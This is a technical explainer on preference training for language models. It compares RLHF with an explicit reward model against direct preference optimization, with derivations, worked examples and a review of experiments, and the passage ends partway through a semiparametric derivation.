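# Explicit Reward Models in Preference Training: Safety Asset or Unnecessary Estimate

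## Training on preferences with and without a reward model

A pretrained language model only predicts the next piece of text. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, and much of that training uses preferences, which are judgments by people or other models about which of two responses to the same prompt is better.

Developers use such judgments in two main ways. In the staged pipeline, which most of the literature calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate model to score responses, then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. The direct pipeline has no separate scoring model and fits the language model to the judgments in one step. Its best-known form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

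The separate scorer is called an explicit reward model because a language model trained directly on preferences also defines a reward, which is implicit in its probabilities. Skipping the explicit model saves work and removes an estimate that could be wrong, but developers who keep it can inspect it, search it for errors and reuse it. Both sides of this dispute rely on the same short piece of algebra.

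### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first response.

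Annotators often record more than which response they prefer. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral midpoint, so annotators had to favor one response. But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of the same course, almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. A strong model can also supply the label instead of a person, and for some prompts a few lines of code are enough. For example, a developer can sample one description of the ocean with an instruction to use only lowercase letters and another without it, then use code to label the one that follows the instruction as "chosen".

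Learning from labels requires some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$, the reward, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

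The logistic curve $\sigma$ is the link function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of winning. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Noise in the labels therefore makes it possible to estimate how far apart two responses are in reward. If one response won every time, the data would show only that its reward was higher.

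Real judges do not fit this model exactly. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A, and to annotators who want different things. A single score per response cannot represent either. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation. Both pipelines, in their standard forms, rely on it equally.

### The staged pipeline

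Developers start from a language model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, and this starting model is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Developers sample pairs of responses from it, and annotators choose the better response in each pair. The result is a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts, each with a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$.

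The reward model $r_\phi$ is usually another copy of the same network with a different last layer. Where the language model outputs a distribution over the next token, the reward model outputs a single number at the end of the response. Training looks for the parameters $\phi$ under which the observed labels are most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(r_\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

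This is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores. Developers typically make only one pass through the data, Lambert notes, to avoid overfitting.

In the second stage they freeze the reward model and look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

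The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot directly differentiate this objective through the sampling step. They instead use reinforcement learning, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses, scores them, subtracts the penalty, and makes the better ones more likely.

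### Deriving the direct loss

The second stage also has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, works through it line by line, and the argument is short. Take one prompt, write the KL divergence out as an average, and divide the objective by $-\beta$, so that maximising becomes minimising:

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log g(x,y)\big], \qquad g(x,y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

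This looks like a KL divergence between $\pi$ and $g$, except that $g$ does not sum to one and so is not a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum,

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

repairs that. The objective becomes a true KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

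$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response's probability equals its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

For a real language model the formula is hard to use as it stands, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

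$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

Anyone who has both models can compute the log ratio $\rho$ for any given response. The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt, the same for every response to it. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward between responses to one prompt, so in the difference the constant cancels. Now put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Its scaled log ratio is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Inserting that into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss, which is the average over all labelled pairs of

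$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the same logistic regression as $\mathcal{L}_R$ and differs only in the source of the scores. The staged pipeline takes them from a network with a scalar output, while the direct pipeline computes them from the policy's own probabilities. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert writes that people often miss that DPO is, at its core, learning a reward model whose optimal policy is the network being trained.

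Each gradient update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The sigmoid term is the probability that the current implicit reward gives to the wrong ordering, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin hardly change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

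### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Their reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × e^reward | Optimal policy | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

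The fourth column adds up to $Z = 2.79$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the optimal policy. Its average reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.32, so it scores 1.03 on the penalised objective. Staying at the reference policy would score 0.70. Always answering C would get the full reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 0.39.

The rewards can also be recovered from the policy, up to a constant. The log ratios in the last column are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. They rise by 1 from A to B and by 1 from B to C, exactly as the rewards do. Each log ratio is 1.03 lower than its reward, and this difference is $\log Z$, the constant that the derivation dropped.

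The direct pipeline would find this policy from labels alone. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C beats A in 88% of comparisons. At the optimum, the 88% of labels that favour C each push the policy towards C with a weight of 0.12, while the 12% that favour A each push it back with a weight of 0.88. These updates cancel on average, so the policy stops changing.

The optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.80 when $\beta$ is 0.5, but only 0.30 when $\beta$ is 3. At the higher value, A is still the most likely response, at 0.38, although it has the lowest reward.

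### What preferences leave undetermined

Adding 100 to the rewards of A, B and C does not change the odds in any comparison between them. The optimal policy also stays the same, because the extra factor cancels against $Z$. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Preferences therefore determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

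When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, their preferences do not determine how rewards compare across prompts, whether those rewards are explicit or implicit. If a reward model gives 4 to a poem and 7 to an answer about tax law, the preference data do not support the conclusion that the tax answer is better, because no annotator compared the two. Any meaning the gap has comes from how the network generalises or from a convention, such as shifting the scores to an average of zero.

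Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the implicit form loses no expressive power. Under mild assumptions, every class of equivalent rewards contains one member that is exactly a log ratio of some policy to the reference policy. However, Raheja and Pochhi point out that the implicit reward is undefined where the reference policy gives a response zero probability, and poorly calibrated where that probability is very small.

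A related problem arises when the labels do not cover every response. Suppose that annotators only ever compare A with C. The DPO loss determines the ratio between the probabilities of A and C but leaves B free. A policy that gives A 0.05, B 0.80 and C 0.15 has the same loss as the optimal policy, even though C, the winner in most comparisons, has become less likely than it was at the start. Lambert shows a milder form of this in a real DPO run on a small Olmo model, where the margin between chosen and rejected responses widened while the probability of the chosen ones could still fall. In the staged pipeline, the reward model must score B by extrapolation, and the policy is trained on that score even if it is wrong.

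### When the two pipelines reach the same policy

Preference training with a reward model and without one share an objective and a loss, and under the right conditions they perform equally well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that both can attain the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective under the true reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, perfect optimisation and realizable model classes, meaning that some setting of the reward model reproduces the true reward and some setting of the language model reproduces the optimal policy.

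Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, reach a similar result that holds for any amount of preference data. They assume that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of reward functions, and that the policy class contains the best-fitting policies. Under these assumptions, fitting a reward by maximum likelihood and then exactly optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO. This follows because describing the same set of models with different parameters does not change the maximum-likelihood fit, which is a textbook property.

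Practice can depart far from these conditions in model size alone. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early staged system, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) describes both pipelines in one notation but gives the reward class and the policy class separate dimensions, so the pipelines' results can differ when the dimensions do. When either class fails to contain the truth, the results can also differ, and either pipeline can do better.

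Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO's derivation relies on the unstated assumption that the optimal policy gives the response people prefer a higher probability than the one they reject. This assumption fails whenever the reference policy favours the worse response so strongly that the gain in reward, divided by $\beta$, does not make up for it. In the example with $\beta = 3$, people prefer C to A, but the optimal policy still produces A more often.

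The observation is correct, but it applies to both pipelines. The derivation does not use the assumption, because substituting log ratios for rewards is an identity whichever response the optimal policy favours. With enough labels from the Bradley-Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the policy that the staged pipeline aims for, which here gives 0.38 to A and 0.30 to C. Yang and colleagues grant that the staged pipeline would also prefer the worse response here, and call that the optimal trade-off. Their complaint is better directed at the KL-penalised objective, which both methods share.

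### Which explicit rewards are in question

By 2026, the term "reward" covers much more than scalar models fitted to comparisons. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reinforcement learning, based respectively on human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics.

Scalar reward models are still standard for human preferences. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), alignment with human intent typically relies on a learned model trained on pairwise preferences in the Bradley-Terry manner. Verifiable rewards come from a program instead. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a response earns 1 if its extracted answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise, with no learned reward model or model judge.

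Rubrics are used for tasks where no program can check the answer. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for the prompt and gives each a positive or negative weight. A language model then judges whether the response meets each one. In the version Plesner and colleagues use for medical questions, the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose urging a patient to seek emergency care has a weight of 5, asking about current medication has a weight of 3, and inventing a dosage has a weight of −4. A response that urges emergency care and invents a dosage, without asking about medication, scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

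Developers also mix these. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines rubric scores, a global score and code-based checks into one training reward. Training with all three gave the best results on an instruction-following test.

The choice between a staged and a direct pipeline arises only where the scorer learns from the preferences. The statistical case for skipping the estimate does not apply to an answer checker, which does not estimate anyone's preferences. It largely does not apply to an off-the-shelf judge with a rubric either, because that judge gets its information from the rubric and its earlier training. The choice does arise for a scalar reward model and for a judge fitted to comparisons, even though the judge's output is text. For example, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*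 (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge on preference pairs, and rewards them when the verdict matches the human label.

Direct training can also involve a scorer. According to Lambert, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 went through an offline stage that included DPO, on data that a generative reward model had already scored. Comparing that with a staged run on raw human labels would confuse the effect of the pipeline with the effect of the data, so a fair comparison has to use the same preferences for both. The remaining difference is that the staged pipeline produces a separate scoring model before it produces a policy, while the direct pipeline produces only a policy, from which anyone who also has the reference policy can compute a score. What does a developer gain or lose by producing that separate model?

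## Whether fitting a reward first loses information

The simplest argument against a separate reward model is that everything it captures about people's preferences comes from labels that DPO can use to train the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues start from this objection because it makes the success of staged training puzzling. The developers of the most capable models mostly fit a reward model first, and in several earlier comparisons doing so had produced better results.

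### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The goal is a good policy, and the reward model has no value apart from that.
2. Training computes the reward model from the preference data, so the model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the data do.
3. Responses that the policy generates later bring in no new human judgments, because the reward model supplies their labels.
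4. A learner with more information about preferences ends up with a policy at least as good as that of a learner with less.
5. Therefore fitting a reward model first can never help, and may hurt.

The claims about the reward model and the later samples rest on a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $\theta$ stand for people's true preferences, $\mathcal{D}$ for the labels, $\hat r$ for the reward model and $\hat\pi$ for the policy trained against it. The reward model depends on $\theta$ only through the labels, and the policy only through the reward model. It follows that

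$$I(\theta;\hat\pi)\ \le\ I(\theta;\hat r)\ \le\ I(\theta;\mathcal{D}),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

Fitting a reward model first does lose information. Suppose 88 of 100 labels favour response C over response A. The reward model turns them into a gap of about 2 points, which doesn't show whether there were 100 labels or 100,000. The rewards also can't represent circular preferences. If each of three responses beats the next in a cycle by 70% to 30%, the best-fitting rewards are all equal.

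But DPO discards the same facts, since it fits the same Bradley-Terry model and its policy is also computed from the data. The inequality shows that nothing computed from the data can contain more information than the data, but not whether a DPO policy retains more than a staged one. For any staged procedure, some direct procedure is at least as good, because a direct procedure could carry out the staged computation internally, but DPO may not be that procedure. Reaching the conclusion from the inequality also requires the fourth premise, that a learner with more information ends up with a better policy.

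The other premises have limits too. One is that the reward model has no value of its own. Developers who want to audit or reuse it would disagree, but their objection doesn't bear on the statistical dispute. The claim about later samples holds only if the reward model learns from the same labels and starts from the same pretrained network as the policy. If annotators label fresh responses during training, or the reward model starts from a larger network, the staged pipeline has more information, which would explain its success.

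### Vapnik's advice and Ng and Russell's view of rewards

Statisticians argued over intermediate estimates long before language models existed. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, advised researchers to solve a problem directly and never to solve a more general one as an intermediate step. In *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (1999) extends this idea to inference directly from the training examples to the test examples. For example, someone who needs to classify ten particular documents does not need a rule that covers every possible document.

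In classification, the indirect method models what the members of each class look like and then applies Bayes' rule, while the direct method models only how to tell the classes apart. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared naive Bayes, an indirect method, with logistic regression, a direct one. Logistic regression had the lower error with unlimited data, but naive Bayes could approach its limit with much less data, so it was sometimes more accurate on small training sets.

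Neither side can rely heavily on this result. Xue and Titterington (2008) warn against extending a comparison of these particular methods to all direct and indirect classifiers. *Discriminative learning can succeed where generative learning fails* also reports a learning problem that a direct algorithm can solve but no algorithm that models each class separately can.

Vapnik's advice applies to preference training only if learning the reward is a more general problem than learning the policy, and it is not clear that it is. For a fixed reference policy and $\beta$, the algebra behind DPO shows that the optimal policy and the reward contain the same information, except for a constant in the reward for each prompt. The choice between them then depends on which is easier to learn from data.

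In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied the related problem of recovering a reward function from observed optimal behaviour. They called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The Gradient gives the example of driving, where a reward might consist of a few weights on features of the situation, whereas a policy has to specify what to do in every situation on the road. Succinctness matters most for the present dispute because a shorter description should take fewer examples to learn.

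Swamy and colleagues point out that Ng and Russell implicitly assumed there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. But a modern reward model is often as large as the policy and can, in principle, express just as many functions.

### Why the detour can cost nothing

Under the conditions of the equivalence theorem of Swamy and colleagues, fitting a reward model first yields the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the preferences. The proof is short when there is no reference policy and a bonus for varied responses replaces the KL penalty. Any policy $\pi$ defines a reward, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$, which is the sum of its token log probabilities. If the explicit reward models can express exactly these functions, both pipelines run the same logistic regression over the same functions, and both arrive at $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$. The reinforcement learning stage then looks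 for the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Since $e^{\log\hat\pi}$ is $\hat\pi$, which is one of the available policies, that stage returns $\hat\pi$.

Fresh samples can be just as redundant when training on demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues consider a method that treats each demonstration as the winner and the model's own response as the loser. With a linear link function, this method has the same expected gradient as ordinary fine-tuning.

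Real networks may not meet the equivalence theorem's conditions. Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, stresses that the theory behind DPO can fail because networks have a finite number of parameters. Swamy and colleagues therefore ran an experiment that matched the theorem's conditions as closely as they could.

### A controlled comparison on summaries

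Swamy and colleagues trained models from the Pythia family of open language models to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens. They first fine-tuned the models on demonstrations, then trained the policies and the reward models on the same roughly 93,000 preference pairs. Each reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, with one linear layer added.

Both arms also used the DPO loss, which removes the usual difference between DPO and PPO. In the staged arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged the trained models' summaries of 600 posts against human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the models won, averaged over three training runs.

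| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Reward model, starting from demonstrations | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Reward model, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

With the same starting point and number of gradient steps, the staged arm was ahead by about six points at both sizes. At 1.4 billion parameters, an extra round of training with a reward model improved the finished DPO policy by almost ten points without new human labels, whereas a second pass of DPO added 2.5. Swamy and colleagues also calculated the regularised likelihood objective itself and found that the extra round with the reward model improved it, so the advantage was not limited to GPT-4o's judgments.

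### Rival explanations

One candidate explanation is that responses from the current policy are valuable in themselves, as Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024. Swamy and colleagues reply that these responses add no new information, because their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data. Given that model, one could in principle compute the optimal policy by dynamic programming, without sampling any responses.

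Another possible explanation is drift. DPO never samples from the policy it is training, so it restrains that policy poorly where the labels give no coverage. Swamy and colleagues accept that drift contributes but doubt that it fully explains the gap, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close it and because SimPO, a direct method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. They also note that both arms of their experiment used the same regulariser, but this point is weaker than it looks because the same formula restrains drift better when the training pairs come from the policy itself.

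Nearly tripling the set of posts for the staged arm raised its win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger. These small gains seem to count against the idea that the extra samples make optimisation easier without adding information, because in that case still more samples should have helped more.

Another possible explanation for the advantage of reward models is that they make better use of varied data than policies do. The human preference pairs compared summaries from many different systems, so Swamy and colleagues built a narrower set, with summaries from the fine-tuned model alone and labels from GPT-4o. DPO reached 56.8% on this set, and a further round with a reward model still raised that to 65.2%. The explanation is surely right for some problems, as they concede with the example of a maze. A reward model can learn what counts as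 a good route just from comparisons in which routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall beat all others, whereas a policy must learn the right direction at every cell.

The remaining rival explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. The measurements agreed with this one. At 1.4 billion parameters, the explicit reward model's likelihood on held-out labels was 0.593, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. Guessing would give 0.5. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward raised its likelihood to 0.567, still below the explicit model's. Likelihood reflects confidence as well as correct ordering, so it could mislead by itself. But the explicit model also did better at best-of-N selection, in which a scorer picks the best of N sampled responses and only the ordering matters.

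In that selection test, every scorer chose among responses from the same policy, so the explicit reward model's advantage cannot come from better samples. Swamy and colleagues still regard "better generalisation" as an incomplete explanation. It only describes the difference, and it is not obvious why two networks with the same starting weights and data would differ on familiar responses, let alone unfamiliar ones.

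### The generation-verification gap

Their own explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. Computer scientists suspect many problems have this generation-verification gap. For example, a Sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a moment to check.

Such a gap does not help by itself when the reward model and the policy are equally large, because the number of candidate functions is then the same. Swamy and colleagues add that large neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent either. So if the true reward is simple, the first stage is likely to find a simple reward model, and the second stage returns only policies that are optimal for that reward. The staged pipeline thus searches a small part of the policy space, while DPO searches all of it.

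Why does DPO not benefit from the same simplicity, given that its policy is also a reward model in disguise? The reason lies in how a language model writes. It chooses one token at a time, so its output for each token must already reflect everything that could follow. With the entropy bonus and $\beta = 1$, the value of adding token $a$ to a partial response $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \log\sum_{y\,\text{beginning with}\,(s,a)} e^{r(y)},$$

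and the optimal policy picks tokens with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$.

Suppose a reward for four-letter strings of As and Bs is 2 if the string has equal numbers of each and 0 otherwise. This rule takes one sentence to state, but the policy needs a different calculation for each beginning. After "A", adding another A leaves one balanced string out of four, and adding B leaves two out of four. Summing $e^{\text{reward}}$ over the four strings gives $e^2+3 = 10.4$ for A and $2e^2+2 = 16.8$ for B, so the policy should choose B with probability 0.62. After "AAB" that probability is 0.88. After "AAA" it is 0.50, since neither letter can balance the string.

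Computing the policy from the reward took a calculation over all possible endings, while recovering the reward from the policy takes only logarithms. Swamy and colleagues argue that because DPO fits token probabilities, it has to learn these $Q$ values from the labels, and so faces the full difficulty of learning to generate. The reward and the policy correspond one to one, but one can still be much harder to learn than the other.

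### Tests of the hypothesis

If judging summaries is simple, a small reward model should be enough. In best-of-N selection, reward models much smaller than the policy gave nearly the same win rates as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones gave no clear improvement. Policy size did matter, across policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters. These results fit the hypothesis that judging summaries is simple, but noisy labels could also explain them by limiting what a larger reward model can learn.

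The hypothesis also makes a riskier prediction that the advantage of fitting a reward first should disappear on tasks where judging is about as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

For the first, they cut the summaries to two words. With so few tokens, a policy has hardly any later tokens to plan for, and deriving the policy from the reward is nearly trivial. GPT-4o wrote the candidate summaries and picked the winners. DPO raised the win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and the extra round with a reward model raised it only to 23.2%. GPT-4o's labels do not explain the smaller gain, because the same extra round had added more than eight points on full-length summaries that GPT-4o also labeled.

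In the second experiment, they made the judging harder by using ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how much of its wording appears, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. Neither the reward model nor the policy saw the references for the test posts. A perfect judge would have to know each reference, and anyone who knew it could simply write it out. The staged method no longer had an advantage. DPO scored 0.354, a further round with the reward model scored 0.352, and a second pass of DPO scored 0.358.

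The two-word result is more persuasive than the one from the reward model without access to the references. That model probably scores summaries poorly, and poor scoring would remove the staged advantage under almost any explanation, including better generalisation. The two-word task instead weakens the advantage by simplifying the writing. But the shorter outputs also have other effects, such as leaving a DPO policy less room to drift on responses that the labels never covered. All of these results concern summaries by small models, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that this hypothesis has the least evidence against it of those they considered.

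Some theoretical support comes from outside preference training. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) reports a result by Setlur and colleagues, who studied learning from expert solutions. They found that the shortfall in reward shrinks like $1/n$ with a verifier but only like $1/\sqrt{n}$ for a policy that imitates varied experts.

### How less information can give a better policy

Swamy and colleagues accept that a reward model holds no more information than the labels and that later samples add none. They reject the fourth premise, that more information means a better policy. That premise would hold for a learner that could extract everything relevant from the data and search all policies without effort, but DPO on a finite dataset can't do both.

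If annotators consistently chose the plainer answer in 200 pairs, a reward model may learn that plainer is better and discard nearly everything else about the pairs. A policy trained directly on the pairs can lower its loss by making the exact wording of the 200 chosen answers more likely, without writing more plainly on new prompts. It may retain more information about the labels and still write worse answers. Discarding detail is useful here because most of the detail was irrelevant.

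Vapnik's theory supports this reply better than his maxim supports the objection. In his bounds, the error on new cases is at most the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the richness of the function class relative to the number of examples. When examples are few, a learner that searches a smaller class can therefore do better, provided the class still contains a good answer. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that bounds of this type predict the behaviour of deep networks poorly, so they rely on the observed tendency of networks to learn simple functions rather than on parameter counts alone.

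Limited search also matters, because mutual information measures what someone could infer with unlimited computing power. In the example with four letters, the rule about balance already determines every probability in the policy, but someone still has to calculate them. For a language model, the reinforcement learning stage uses some computation to approximate these probabilities. Its samples add no information about people's preferences beyond what the labels contain, but they help train the model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

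The original argument holds when these advantages disappear. Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap would vanish with unlimited labels and exact optimisation, because the data would then determine the right policy everywhere. In their summarisation experiments, however, the gap stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes they tried. The argument also holds when judging is no easier than writing, and a developer can then skip the reward model without losing policy quality. If the true reward is complicated and the first stage fits a simple one anyway, the two-stage pipeline can do worse, because it limits the search to policies that are optimal for the wrong reward.

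Swamy and colleagues prove that when the reinforcement learning stage is exact, staged training gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. In principle, a direct method restricted to those policies would do equally well without a separate reward model, but the researchers know of no practical way to impose the restriction except by fitting a reward first.

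## Estimating the policy without a reward or a known choice curve

Swamy and colleagues defend the reward model based on how real networks learn from limited data. Their argument leaves open whether finding the right policy requires a reward estimate at all. DPO avoids a separate reward model but, like the standard staged pipeline, assumes that a logistic curve turns differences in reward into choice probabilities. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, drops both the reward model and the assumed curve by adapting econometric methods for studying choices when the curve is unknown.

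### Semiparametric models and the efficiency bound

A parametric model describes data with a fixed list of unknown numbers, such as the mean and variance of a normal distribution. A semiparametric model specifies the structure of one part of the problem and leaves another part unrestricted. Suppose an economist wants to know how commuters weigh time against money when they choose between a bus and a car. The economist might assume the choice depends on a weighted sum of the differences in time and cost, but leave open the curve that turns this sum into a probability of taking the bus.

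The economist wants the weights and estimates the curve only because the weights depend on it. The curve is therefore a nuisance, and its estimate is a nuisance estimate. For a developer who wants only a policy, the reward function and the link function are both nuisances.

The efficiency bound measures how precise an estimate can be in such a model. The variance of many estimators shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows, and the bound is the smallest constant of proportionality that any regular estimator can reach in large samples. "Regular" rules out estimators such as one that always returns 3, which has no variance but is right only if the true value is 3. With normally distributed data, the sample mean reaches the bound for estimating the centre. The sample median has a variance about 57% higher, so it needs about 57% more data for the same precision. The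 bound can be higher when a nuisance is unknown, so the commuters' weights are generally harder to estimate when the economist must learn the curve from the same data.

### What a wrong curve does to the policy

One of the link functions in Kallus's simulations is the average of two steep logistic curves, centred on reward differences of −1.5 and 1.5. Judges with this curve barely react to small reward differences but react sharply to larger ones. A developer who assumes the Bradley-Terry model estimates the reward difference as the logarithm of the odds of winning, with the following results.

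| True lead in reward | Share of comparisons won | Lead inferred under Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.76 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the inferred lead for an actual lead of 2 is 11.5 times the inferred lead for an actual lead of 1, when it should be twice as large. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 1$. If the better response leads by 1, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.73, but DPO gives it 0.56. If it leads by 2, the optimal policy gives it 0.88, but DPO gives it 0.94. Changing $\beta$ cannot correct both errors, because it multiplies every inferred lead by the same factor.

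DPO still favours the right response to each prompt, but it moves too far from the reference policy on prompts where judges nearly agree and not far enough on prompts where they are divided. A staged pipeline that fits its reward model with the logistic loss has the same error.

### From the best policy to a single index

Kallus replaces the KL penalty with a limit, $\kappa$, on the average KL divergence from the reference policy. The target is the policy with the highest average reward within that limit. The theory covers other divergences, but KL gives the simplest formulas. If the limit is tight enough to affect the solution, the best policy $\pi^*$ has the same form as before, except that the limit determines the constant, now written $\beta^*$. Judges prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\Phi^*\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big)$. The developer doesn't know the reward $r^*$ or the curve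 $\Phi^*$, except that the curve rises from 0 to 1.

As in the derivation of DPO, the reward equals $\beta^*$ times the log ratio $\rho^*$ of the best policy to the reference policy, plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the difference between two responses:

$$r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)=\beta^*\,t^*(x,y_1,y_2),\qquad t^*(x,y_1,y_2)=\rho^*(x,y_1)-\rho^*(x,y_2).$$

Putting this into the choice probability gives

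$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\Phi^*\big(\beta^* t^*\big)=\Psi^*(t^*),\qquad \Psi^*(u)=\Phi^*(\beta^*u).$$

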